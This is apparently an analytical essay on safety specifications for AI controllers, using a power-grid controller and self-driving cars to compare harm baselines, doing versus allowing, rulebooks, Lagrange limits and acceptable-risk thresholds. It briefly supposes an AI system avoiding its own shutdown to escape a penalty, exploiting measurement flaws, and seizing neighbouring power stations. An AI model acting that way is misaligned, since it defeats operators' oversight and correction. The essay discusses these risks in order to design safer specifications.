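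All these methods have trouble distinguishing between preventing harm and interfering unnecessarily. The 2020 method rewards the system for keeping a future task possible only to the extent that the task would also have been possible if the system had done nothing. The system therefore has no reason to take a customer's sushi, even if the customer is choking on it and needs help. Krakovna and colleagues accept that doing nothing can end badly, but say that such outcomes "don't count as side effects of the agent's actions". They leave the choice of baseline to future work.

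In one of the gridworlds that Turner and colleagues use, a pallet moves towards a human, and the system loses two points if it blocks the pallet. This rule works for a delivery but would be dangerous if the pallet were about to crush somebody. Their penalty also covers changes for the better, partly because a system penalized only for losses could gain by avoiding its own shutdown. Preventing a blackout would therefore be penalized as a very large change. The more recent *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight of such a penalty while the system runs, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But somebody still has to choose the baseline action for the penalty it builds on.

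### The human operator and the best available action

A grid company could instead compare the controller with the staff who ran the grid before it. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on formal rules for autonomous vehicles, makes a similar proposal for cars: people can reasonably expect a driverless car to be as safe as a human driver doing the same task. Another possible baseline is the best action available. On the stormy evening, the expected number of deaths that each baseline would have avoided is:

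| Baseline | Cut off the district | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.9 | 0 |
| Human operators who would have made the cut | 0 | 19.9 |
| The action with the fewest expected deaths | 0 | 19.9 |
| The best action in hindsight | 0.9 | 19.9 |

The 19.9 comes from a 10 per cent chance that 199 people die who would have survived a cut. With a limit of 0.1, the second and third baselines reverse the verdict, even though the storm and the grid are the same.

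The performance of human operators is a natural baseline when a controller first replaces them, but less so later. Someone has to decide whether to use the best operator, the average one or a tired one. The baseline also excuses every death that the operators would have failed to prevent, including deaths that only a machine could have prevented by reacting within a second. After ten years, there may be no operators left who remember how to run the grid by hand. The public may also expect the controller to do better than the operators did. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, assume that society will accept driverless cars only if they cause a thousand times fewer deaths per hour than human drivers do.

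If harm is measured against the best available action, it no longer matters whether the controller does harm or allows it. "Best" can mean best on the information available, or best in hindsight. In hindsight, the controller should make the cut if a blackout was coming and wait if it wasn't. No controller can know in advance which is true, so either choice falls short in one of the two cases. Such a shortfall is usually called regret, and Dalrymple's revised thesis lists "regret calculations" among the things a specification language should be able to express.

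This baseline also makes the controller responsible for everything it could have done, which for a powerful AI system is a great deal. If the system could take over a neighbouring region's power stations, failing to do so during a shortage might count as harm. Few people who worry about AI systems seizing control would want a safety specification to count that as harm.

### Machines that cannot safely stop

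Computer scientists draw a distinction that sounds like the one between doing and allowing harm. Since Leslie Lamport's work in 1977, they have called "bad things don't happen" a safety property and "good things do happen" a liveness property. A safety property fails irreparably at a definite moment, while a liveness property has no such moment because the good thing may still happen. For a power grid controller, "the controller never cuts off a hospital" is a safety property, and "every district eventually gets its power back" is a liveness property. A controller that does nothing satisfies the first but may well violate the second.

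A safety specification can require a system to prevent harm as well as forbid it from causing harm. For example, "every district gets its power back within two hours" is a safety property, because once a district has been without power for more than two hours, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A duty to rescue people is therefore no harder to write down than a ban on hurting them, as long as it has a deadline, so the mathematics is no reason to leave such duties out.

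The do-nothing formula compares two courses of events, so it is neither a safety property nor a liveness property, both of which apply to one course at a time. An auditor could use a complete log of the evening to check whether any district was dark for over two hours, but not whether the dead resident would have lived if the controller had done nothing.

Engineers often build machines to stop when something goes wrong. That is safe for a lift or a factory robot, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues consider a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If each action is judged against a baseline of doing nothing at that step, the system would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Stopping would also be a dangerous choice for a system controlling an electricity grid,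 because supply has to match demand from one moment to the next.

ARIA's thesis describes a better fallback. Before every action, a verifier checks that a backup controller could still return the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, which on a stormy evening might mean cutting off a district. Yet under the do-nothing formula, a backup that did nothing would be perfect, since it would meet the specification in every situation. Specification writers could avoid this contradiction by using a competent backup controller as the baseline. Deaths that the backup would have prevented would then count as harm, though somebody would have to decide how competent the backup should be.

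### Blame on the road

The most developed specification that separates causing harm from suffering it comes from work on self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. A car surrounded by traffic has no absolutely safe action, because any of the cars around it might swerve into it. It could be sure of avoiding that situation only by staying off the road.

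Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore promises only that the car will never cause a crash. It turns the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, into five rules:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car in front.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when changing lanes.
3. Do not seize the right of way.
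4. Take extra care where visibility is poor.
5. Prevent a crash whenever you can do so without causing a different one.

To satisfy the first rule, a car must keep at least this distance from the car in front:

D = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed w. The rear car takes time ρ (rho) to respond, accelerating at no more than a during that time, and then brakes at no less than b. The formula assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B. If D is negative, the required distance is zero.

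Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), with ρ at half a second, a at 2 metres per second squared and b at 4. The rear car must stay 60 metres behind if B is 6, 79 metres if B is 8, and 135 metres if B has no limit, which means the front car could stop instantly. If regulators set B at 6 and the front car brakes at 8, the rear car may hit it while still meeting its specification. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that regulators should set these values because they determine what drivers may assume about each other. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving fundamentally social because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

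Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give RSS a strong defence by proving that there will be no collisions if every car follows the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a proof, built with a theorem prover, for cars driving one behind the other. Every crash between cars therefore happens because somebody broke a rule or an assumption, so every danger is somebody's responsibility.

The grid lacks this property because a storm can't be assigned duties and no other controller shares the job. Even if everyone in the region obeyed a rule against causing harm, the expected number of deaths would still be 20. Blame is a good basis for a specification only where the harm would be prevented if all the parties met their duties.

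The fifth rule also requires the car to brake or swerve when another driver behaves improperly and a crash is coming, provided that it breaks none of its duties to other road users. The rule covers only crashes in which the car itself would be involved, so it doesn't oblige an empty self-driving car to block a runaway lorry heading for a school bus.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an online essay that defends guaranteed-safe AI, takes RSS as its main example. It argues that safety among many parties means not causing harm, since nobody can guarantee that no harm will occur. Yet it also expresses the hope that a car would dodge a speeding vehicle even if it then hit a different car, as long as this reduced the damage, which the fifth rule forbids. Even people who favour a specification based on blame may want exceptions when causing a small harm would prevent a much larger one. The essay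 also accepts that not causing harm is too weak a standard elsewhere, because an AI system that explained how to make a biological weapon would only have enabled somebody else to do harm.

### Doing and allowing

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. In "The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect" (1967), Philippa Foot argued that doctors may save five patients with a scarce drug, even if a sixth patient who needs the whole supply will die, but may not save the five by killing a healthy person to make a medicine from the body. She explained the difference by saying that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them.

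Warren Quinn gave a deeper reason in "Actions, Intentions, and Consequences" (1989). He argued that people should have the main say in what others do to them because their bodies and lives belong to them. If it were permissible to kill one person whenever that saved two, everyone's life would be available to use for the common good.

English and American law makes a similar distinction. A stranger who watches a child drown generally commits no offence, although France and Germany punish people who fail to give help they could easily have given.

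James Rachels attacked the distinction between causing harm and allowing it in "Active and Passive Euthanasia" (1975), with a story about two men who will each inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones only allowed a death, yet he seems just as wicked as Smith.

Shelly Kagan thought that such pairs of cases prove less than they appear to, because a difference that doesn't matter in one setting may matter in another. But he too rejected the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), he argued that nobody has found a way to draw the distinction that both fits common intuitions and explains why it should matter.

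A power cut is hard to classify as either causing harm or failing to prevent it. Most people say that a doctor who switches off a ventilator because treatment has become hopeless lets the patient die, whereas an intruder who flips the same switch kills the patient. A grid company that cuts off a district could be withdrawing its own help, like the doctor, or taking away something that residents have a right to expect.

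### Whether the arguments apply to a machine in charge

One common defence of the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it is that a person who had to prevent every preventable death would have no time left for a life of their own. This defence has little force for an AI grid controller, which has no personal life to give up.

Quinn's argument applies better to AI systems because it concerns the victims rather than the agent. The resident who dies in the power cut has the same claim whether a machine or an engineer opens the switch, and may find it worse to be at the mercy of a machine that decides by adding up lives. The worry about meddling is stronger for AI systems than for people, because an AI system with an unlimited duty to prevent harm and enough power would have a reason to run everything, while a neighbour with the same duty would be a nuisance.

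However, defenders of the distinction do not think it excuses people who are in charge. Foot's paper also introduced the runaway tram, whose driver can steer only towards five workers or towards one. Foot said the driver should steer towards the one, because he would be killing people on either track and should kill as few as possible. The law can also hold parents, lifeguards and others who have taken on responsibility for someone's safety liable for harm they fail to prevent. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), an English court convicted a railway gatekeeper of manslaughter for failing to close the gate of a level crossing before he went to lunch. A train had hit a cart and killed a man.

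A controller that runs a region's electricity is much more like the tram driver or the gatekeeper than the stranger beside a pond, because its operators took over the job from people who would have had to answer for a blackout. So for harm within that job, doing nothing is the wrong baseline, and what a competent operator would do is a better one. The do-nothing baseline still makes sense outside the job, where it gives the controller no reason to interfere in matters nobody put it in charge of. It can also help within the job by showing what the controller would be doing to the resident who dies in the power cut, as long as the decision doesn't rest on that comparison alone.

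Someone has to decide which harms the system is responsible for preventing. Suppose an AI controller cuts power to a district and a hospital's emergency generator fails. The grid company may say that the hospital is responsible for its generator. The hospital may answer that the controller had data showing the generator was broken and could have cut power to a different district.

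## Absolute limits or weighted costs for different kinds of harm

Once people have decided which harms a system is responsible for, they still have to say what it should do when it can reduce one harm only by increasing another. Suppose the grid company has two ways to protect people who depend on medical equipment. It could collect live readings from the devices in their 2,000 homes, so that the controller knows whose batteries are low, but this would expose private health data. It could also release water from a reservoir to generate emergency power, but this would damage the river below. The expected effects in a year are:

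| Plan | Deaths | Homes monitored | River damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: neither | 2 | 0 | 0 km |
| B: monitoring | 1 | 2,000 | 0 km |
| C: reservoir | 1.2 | 0 | 30 km |
| D: both | 0.5 | 2,000 | 30 km |

Each of these plans is best under some reasonable way of combining the harms.

### Four ways to combine harms

A weighted sum puts every harm on one scale:

minimise w₁C₁(π) + w₂C₂(π) + … + wₙCₙ(π)

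Cᵢ(π) is the expected amount of harm i under policy π, and the weight wᵢ is the cost of one unit of that harm. Suppose a death counts as £10 million, monitoring a home as £2,000 and a kilometre of damaged river as £300,000. The four plans then cost £20 million, £14 million, £21 million and £18 million, so the controller should follow Plan B. If a death counts as £2 million instead, Plan A is cheapest.

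Some compromises can never win under a weighted sum. Imagine one plan with 10 units of privacy loss, another with 10 units of river damage, and a third with 6 units of each. Whatever the weights, one of the first two plans scores better than the third. Yet many people would choose the third, and it is the only one that passes if neither harm may exceed 7 units. (Tossing a coin between the first two plans would give 5 expected units of each harm, which looks better still, but residents might object to having their privacy depend on a coin.)

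The second structure gives each harm its own limit:

minimise cost(π), subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every harm i

Computer scientists call this a constrained Markov decision process when the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action taken. Only Plan C meets the limits of 1.5 deaths, 500 monitored homes and 40 kilometres of river. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a safety specification could be a list of linear inequalities on the probabilities of reaching certain states. Such a list can limit each harm separately, but it can also cap a weighted total.

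Strict priority ranks the harms themselves. Policy π beats π′ if:

Cₖ(π) < Cₖ(π′), where k is the highest-ranked harm on which they differ

This ordering is also called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. If deaths come first, the controller should follow Plan D, even if D saved only one more life than B in a million years.

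The fourth structure, the rulebook, comes from the self-driving car company nuTonomy. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define a rule as a function that gives every course of events a number for how badly it violates the rule. Zero means full compliance. Some rules outrank others, but the authors of a rulebook need not rank every pair. One course of events, x, is at least as good as another, y, if:

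for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, x may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. Suppose the top rule on the grid counts expected deaths above 1.5 a year, and the rules on privacy and the river come below it, unranked against each other. Plan A breaks the top rule. Plan D does no better than B or C on the top rule and adds a second kind of damage. That leaves B and C, with neither ranked above the other.

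Dalrymple and colleagues propose a rulebook as the specification for a self-driving car, with a smaller set of core rules for its backup system. Rulebooks can include two of the other structures. If every rule has its own rank, the result is strict priority, and developers may merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules and estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals".

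They also prove that developers can add a new rule at the bottom of a rulebook without changing any existing preference, but adding one higher up may change some. A harm that people notice late, such as the distress of living under constant monitoring, will therefore tend to start with the lowest priority unless somebody reconsiders the whole ranking.

### The price a limit implies

A limit implies a price on life whenever meeting it costs money, though people sometimes favour limits to avoid setting such a price. Suppose the grid company can lower expected deaths from 2 to 1 a year for £5 million, and from 1 to 0.5 for a further £10 million. A regulator who sets the limit at 1 makes the company pay £5 million per death averted. Tightening the limit to 0.5 makes it pay a further £10 million to avert half a death, or £20 million per death.

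Mathematicians find this price with a Lagrange multiplier, λ (lambda), which turns the limit d into a charge:

L(π, λ) = cost(π) + λ × (deaths(π) − d)

One raises λ until the cheapest policy, including the charge, meets the limit. At that point λ is the amount the company would save, per death, if the regulator loosened the limit slightly. With three levels of safety to choose from, the company's spending plus the charge for deaths comes to:

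| Price per death | 2 deaths | 1 death | 0.5 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million | **£4 million** | £7 million | £16 million |
| £10 million | £20 million | **£15 million** | £20 million |
| £30 million | £60 million | £35 million | **£30 million** |

Bold marks the cheapest choice in each row. Because there are only three levels, a limit of 1 is consistent with any price between £5 million and £20 million. If the company would have met the limit anyway, λ is zero.

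Governments publish prices of this kind. The UK Department for Transport values preventing a road death at a little over £2 million. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million, or about £10 million. The British figure comes from surveys of what people would pay for slightly lower risks, and the American one from the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs. Both put a price on small reductions in risk across many people, not on a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their own risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.

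On the British figure, neither safety improvement is worth its cost. On the American figure, the first is and the second isn't.

Defenders of limits can accept this arithmetic and reply that the price is only a by-product. Limits and weights behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose the cost of both improvements doubles. Under a limit of one expected death a year, the number of expected deaths stays the same and the bill rises to £10 million. Under a fixed weight of £8 million per death, the controller goes from choosing one expected death a year to choosing two. A specification writer therefore has to decide whether to fix the number of expected deaths or the price put on preventing each one.

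Even so, the implied price can reveal waste. If road engineers could prevent deaths for £2 million each, the £10 million that averts half a death on the grid could avert five on the roads. This objection is strongest when one public body pays for both. If a private grid company saves the money, the savings may go to shareholders instead of safer roads.

### The case for absolute limits

One argument for absolute limits appeals to rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that rights restrict what anyone may do to a person and are not goals to be balanced against one another. On this view, nobody may violate one person's rights even to prevent two similar violations by others. A numerical limit captures only part of this idea, because a controller limited to 1.5 expected deaths a year may still cause deaths up to that number to save trivial sums of money. A ban on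 a particular act, such as deliberately cutting off an occupied hospital, is closer to what Nozick meant.

Another argument for limits is that they are harder to manipulate. Under a weighted sum, a grid company could justify more deaths by exaggerating the money saved or by persuading an official to lower one weight. With a separate limit on deaths, no estimate of savings, however inflated, can justify exceeding it. Similarly, Censi and colleagues say that when a car learns local driving habits for its lower-ranked rules, even deliberately misleading data cannot compromise the safety rules at the top. This holds only if nobody can tamper with the top rules themselves. A company that cannot raise the limit on deaths may still try to change what counts as a death caused by the controller.

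Absolute limits also fit Dalrymple and colleagues' requirement that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely and then stop. A system that must minimise a weighted sum always has an incentive to lower its score slightly further, and may do so by exploiting a flaw in the measurements.

This argument supports giving the system a target it can meet and then stop, more than it supports separate limits for each kind of harm. A weighted total can also provide such a target if the specification only requires the total to stay below £15 million. A limit also doesn't remove the pressure from the system's other goals. If the controller minimises cost subject to a limit of 1.5 deaths, and safety costs money, it will tend to settle at exactly 1.5 deaths. It could then save money by exploiting any flaw in how the specification counts deaths.

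### Limits that conflict and priorities that never yield

Sometimes no available action meets every limit. On the first stormy evening, a verifier that could only approve or reject would have rejected both cutting off the district and waiting.

Rulebooks avoid this deadlock because they rank bad outcomes as well as good ones. Censi and colleagues use "no concept of infeasibility", since a car about to crash must still choose the least catastrophic option. They therefore recommend rules that measure how bad a violation is. A rule against hitting people, for example, can measure the energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a collision will at least slow down.

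*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a planner that relaxes rules in a fixed order. With three groups of rules, the planner first tries to satisfy them all. If it can't, it relaxes only the lowest group, then only the middle one, then both, and relaxes the top group only if those options fail. It would break every rule in the two lower groups before breaking one in the top group.

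The main weakness of strict priority is that a tiny reduction in the highest-ranked harm outweighs any amount of the others. Since two policies almost never have exactly the same estimated risk of death, privacy and the river would hardly ever affect the decisions of a controller that puts deaths first.

In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, ranking collisions by fault led a driving planner to choose a faster crash. The planner was driving at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared 12 metres ahead, too close to avoid a crash. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority over avoiding others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

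Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, softens strict priority with thresholds. Each rule gets a measure of risk, ρ (rho), such as an average or a worst case, and a tolerable level, γ (gamma). Only the excess counts as a violation:

max{ρ(π) − γ, 0}

Once a policy brings a top-ranked risk below its threshold, further reductions don't count in the policy's favor, and lower-ranked rules can affect which policy the planner chooses.

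The outcome depends on the thresholds as well as the order of the rules, so regulators who published only the order would leave it open. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. It can keep going, slow down gently, brake to a stop, or move a metre out of its lane. Slowing down gently would make a collision less severe, but it may encourage someone to cross, which raises the chance of a collision from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Avoiding collisions is always the most important rule. If the tolerable chance of a collision is 0.1 per cent, the car should keep going. If it is lower, the car should either stop or move over, depending on whether a metre's deviation is tolerable. If the threshold instead applies to the severity of the worst possible collision, slowing down gently can be best.

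### Absolute prohibitions under risk

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises a deeper problem for absolute prohibitions. A skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. If the skier is trying to kill them, shooting may be justified as defence. But if the skier knows nothing of the danger, an absolute ban on intentionally killing innocent people forbids it. It is unclear what the ban implies when nobody is sure whether the skier means to kill them.

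If the ban applies whenever there is any chance that the skier is innocent, it forbids almost everything. Michael Huemer argues in the blog post *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* that nobody could go near anyone else, because there is always some risk of killing them. The ban could instead apply only when the skier is certainly innocent, but people are almost never certain, so it would almost never apply.

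The remaining option is to set a threshold. Suppose that shooting someone is permissible if the chance that they are innocent is below 5 per cent, and that two skiers, each threatening a different group, both have a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting either one alone is permissible, but shooting both is forbidden because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every theory that gives some reasons infinitely greater weight than others risks becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical in this way.

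Engineers will recognise this puzzle as a matter of the exposure unit, since a controller can meet a limit on every decision and still be fairly likely to cause harm within a year. A constrained Markov decision process partly avoids the puzzle because its limits apply to the whole policy over the whole period. But similar problems remain between systems and between periods. Two neighbouring controllers can each meet a limit that their regions together exceed. A controller with a yearly allowance may also have to refuse a power cut in December that it would have made in January, because it has already used up the allowance.

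Some philosophers think absolutists can answer the objection. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) does so with ordinary expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. One way is to let the value of lesser goods level off. If inconvenience can never count for more than a hundredth of a death, then no amount of it justifies a certain death, but enough of it can justify a risk of death below 1 per cent. A specification writer could use this formula, but if the controller takes a risk of just under 1 per cent for convenience on a thousand separate occasions, nearly ten people can be expected to die.

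Some people who study precaution also defend strict priority. They interpret the precautionary principle as an instruction to avoid catastrophe first and consider other losses afterwards. Stefánsson (2024) argues in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that any such model permits circular preferences, leads to paralysis, or gives extreme importance to the smallest possible difference in value.

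These objections apply much more strongly to strict priority and zero limits than to ordinary numerical limits on a whole policy. A regulator who sets a numerical limit has already accepted some risk, and only needs to specify the period and the systems it covers.

### Experiments with robots, language models and cars

Experiments suggest that limits are easier for developers to use than weights. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained simulated robots to reach goals without touching hazards. Robots trained only to reach the goals did so by ignoring the hazards. Those trained with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier learned to stay close to the limit, but did less well on the task. Another method, designed to respect limits during training, often exceeded them.

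*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai, Pan and colleagues, compared limits with fixed weights for training a language model to be both helpful and harmless. Extreme weights produced a model that did well on one goal and badly on the other. Moderate weights worked better, but not as well as a multiplier that rose when the model was too harmful and fell when it was safe enough. The multiplier is itself a weight by the end of training, but it has the advantage that developers can state the result they want and let the algorithm find the weight that produces it.

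Neither experiment provides a guarantee, because both methods control average harm as measured during training. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) comes closer, with an algorithm that has a proven limit on how far its chosen policy could be from the best one. In simulation, a car had to merge into a gap between two others on a motorway. The rules, in order of priority, were to avoid a collision, avoid making the car behind brake hard, keep a three-second gap and drive comfortably. The starting path already met the collision threshold but made the rear driver brake too hard in the worst cases. The algorithm corrected this in less than a millisecond and reached its final path within 22 milliseconds, not counting the time spent simulating the other cars. The proof depends on a figure for how sharply risk can change from one path to the next, which Wongpiromsarn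 estimated from samples in this test.

The rule in that experiment sets a gap of three seconds, but its threshold allows an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst cases. A car that left a one-second gap could therefore comply.

Developers can use people's judgments to order the rules instead of guessing. *ScenicRules* (2026) starts with a ranking and repeatedly swaps pairs of rule groups, keeping the swap that best matches people's judgments about which driving is better. The resulting rulebooks agreed with those judgments significantly more often than the original did. The original ranking therefore did not reflect what those people wanted, though other people might want something else.

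### Harms that resist comparison

All four structures raise the question of whether a correct ranking exists. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that sometimes none does. He called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Suppose a planner cannot say whether monitoring 2,000 homes is worse than damaging 30 kilometres of river. If the two were equally bad, damaging only 29 kilometres would be less bad than monitoring the homes. But many people would still be undecided, which suggests that the original two options were not equally bad.

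Raz also thought that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. A person who would sell a friendship for the right sum does not understand friendship. Some residents may feel the same way about selling their medical privacy for £2,000.

If Raz is right, research cannot find the true weight of privacy against the river, so a weighted sum would contain an invented number. A specification should leave the two unranked, as a rulebook can.

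Ruth Chang disagreed, arguing in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She called this fourth relation being "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo are an example. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. If we imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that one small improvement makes comparison with Mozart impossible.

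A specification can express parity as a range of weights. Suppose monitoring a home counts as anything from £1,000 to £10,000, and the other weights stay at £10 million per death and £300,000 per kilometre. Plan B then costs between £12 million and £30 million, and Plan C costs £21 million, so neither is better across the whole range. If the reservoir damaged 100 kilometres of river, Plan C would cost £42 million and Plan B would be better at every weight in the range. A rulebook that left privacy and the river unranked could not rank the plans in either case, nor could it choose between monitoring one home and destroying every river in the region. That seems a good reason to prefer a range of weights when people can agree on its ends.

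Whichever account is right, the controller still has to choose, and unranked options can lead it to a worse choice. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car can take path b, c or d. Path c is better than d, but b is unranked against both. A planner that allows any switch between unranked paths could change from c to b and then from b to d, ending on a worse path than it started with.

Censi and colleagues therefore have developers complete the ranking before the car drives, and Wongpiromsarn's algorithm also starts from a complete ranking. ARIA has looked for other ways to fill such gaps. In its 2024 call for social scientists, it invited methods for merging several specifications into one score and for mapping the available trade-offs so that groups can bargain over them. Censi and colleagues want informed public debate, not engineers, to settle the priorities that concern safety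 and liability, and would let manufacturers treat the rest as "implementation details". On the grid, the choice between medical privacy and the river might well be treated as an implementation detail.

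## Choosing a tolerable probability of harm

People who agree on what counts as harm, and on which harms matter most, still have to decide how probable each harm is allowed to be. A limit of zero would rule out almost every action, so somebody has to set a higher limit and defend it to the people who bear the risk.

### Where a number can come from

One approach is to look at the risks people already take. Starr, an engineer, argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that society had found, by trial and error, acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and accidental deaths. If so, accident statistics should show what risks people will accept. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit. On that rule, a technology with twice the benefit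 could be eight times as dangerous, and a regulator could calculate ε from economic data.

The rule failed when Otway and Cohen reanalysed Starr's figures in *Revealed Preferences* (1975). Miners' wages fitted the cube rule only if the whole wage was counted as compensation for danger. Once Otway and Cohen subtracted two dollars an hour of basic pay, the relationship was close to a straight line. Risk rose with the benefit to the power 1.8 for voluntary activities and to the sixth power for involuntary ones, though the involuntary curve was based on only three points. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gave $100. Otway and Cohen doubted that any such simple formula exists. They also pointed out that people act on the risks they perceive, often with poor information, while the statistics record only the actual risks.

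Another approach is to ask people what safety is worth to them. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* describes a hypothetical ballot in which every household learns how a safety programme would change its risks, then states the most it would pay for the programme. The programme's benefit is the sum of these amounts. This method includes anxieties that accident statistics miss, but poor households can offer less than rich ones, so their safety counts for less unless somebody corrects for income.

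Cost-benefit analysis uses such values to set the threshold at the point where reducing risk further would cost more than it is worth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that few regulators have done this systematically, with shipping a notable exception. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. That may be why so many use the same figure for an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year, and it makes their agreement weaker evidence that the figure is right.

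A regulator can also compare a new technology with the one it replaces, as American regulators did with nuclear power and coal. For an AI grid controller, the comparison would be with the grid's human operators. Such a comparison is easy to explain, but it assumes the old level of risk was acceptable. It is also of little use for a technology that people will use far more than its predecessor, since total harm can rise even if each use is safer.

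All these methods are meant to find a level of risk that is acceptable in itself. In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and their co-authors argued that no such level exists, because people accept options, not risks. Someone who drives home late at night accepts the danger along with the benefit of sleeping in their own bed. The same person might refuse a smaller danger if they could avoid it without giving anything up. A one in 10,000 chance of dying in a power cut could be acceptable if every alternative were worse, but not if a £50 battery would remove it.

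Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, an article with the same title as the book, turned this into a test: a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires only that the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers, not that they actually do so. Fischhoff thought that people who often lose in such decisions had good reason to object. An AI controller that made 998,000 residents better off and 2,000 equipment users worse off would fail this test unless the company gave those users something they valued more than the safety they lost.

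Taken literally, the test gives every resident a veto. Fischhoff accepted that nobody can interview everyone about everything, and proposed the test as a presumption that a political process could overrule. He also saw that regulators want a fixed number because it settles the ethical question once and lets technical staff check compliance mechanically. A verifier needs a number for the same reason. Under the argument about options, specification writers can still supply one, but it sums up a comparison between the alternatives they had at the time. They should repeat the comparison when a better alternative appears.

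### The British scheme

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, combines fixed limits with a continuing duty to look for improvements. It first set out its limits for nuclear power stations. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies the same scheme to other industries and divides risks into three regions:

| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | Consequence |
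|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must become safer or stop, except in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more |

HSE justifies the lowest figure by comparing it with risks people already face. Averaged over a lifetime, people have about a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year from all causes, so another one in a million makes very little difference. Electricity kills about one person in a million each year and saves many more. The upper limits have a weaker justification because they reflect international agreements about the activities that are hardest to control, and HSE admits that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, even farming, forestry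 and fishing on land killed only 1 worker in 12,984.

Most decisions therefore fall in the middle region, where an operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Guidance from HSE (2025) does not define "gross" and suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances. The definition can determine which measures are required. The grid company's two safety improvements cost £5 million and £20 million per death averted. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the first costs 2.5 times its benefit and the second costs 10 times. The company must take the first measure if "gross" means more than three times the benefit, but can refuse both if it means more than twice.

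A verifier could check a formal version of this duty. The policy π would have to stay below the upper limit, and there would have to be no safer policy π′ in the model for which:

cost(π′) − cost(π) ≤ G × V × (deaths(π) − deaths(π′))

V is the value of preventing a death, and G is the largest ratio of cost to benefit that isn't grossly disproportionate. The proof would cover only the policies in the model. If somebody invented a cheaper home battery, the controller would still pass until an engineer added the battery to the model. The company's legal duty, however, would apply as soon as the battery was a practicable option.

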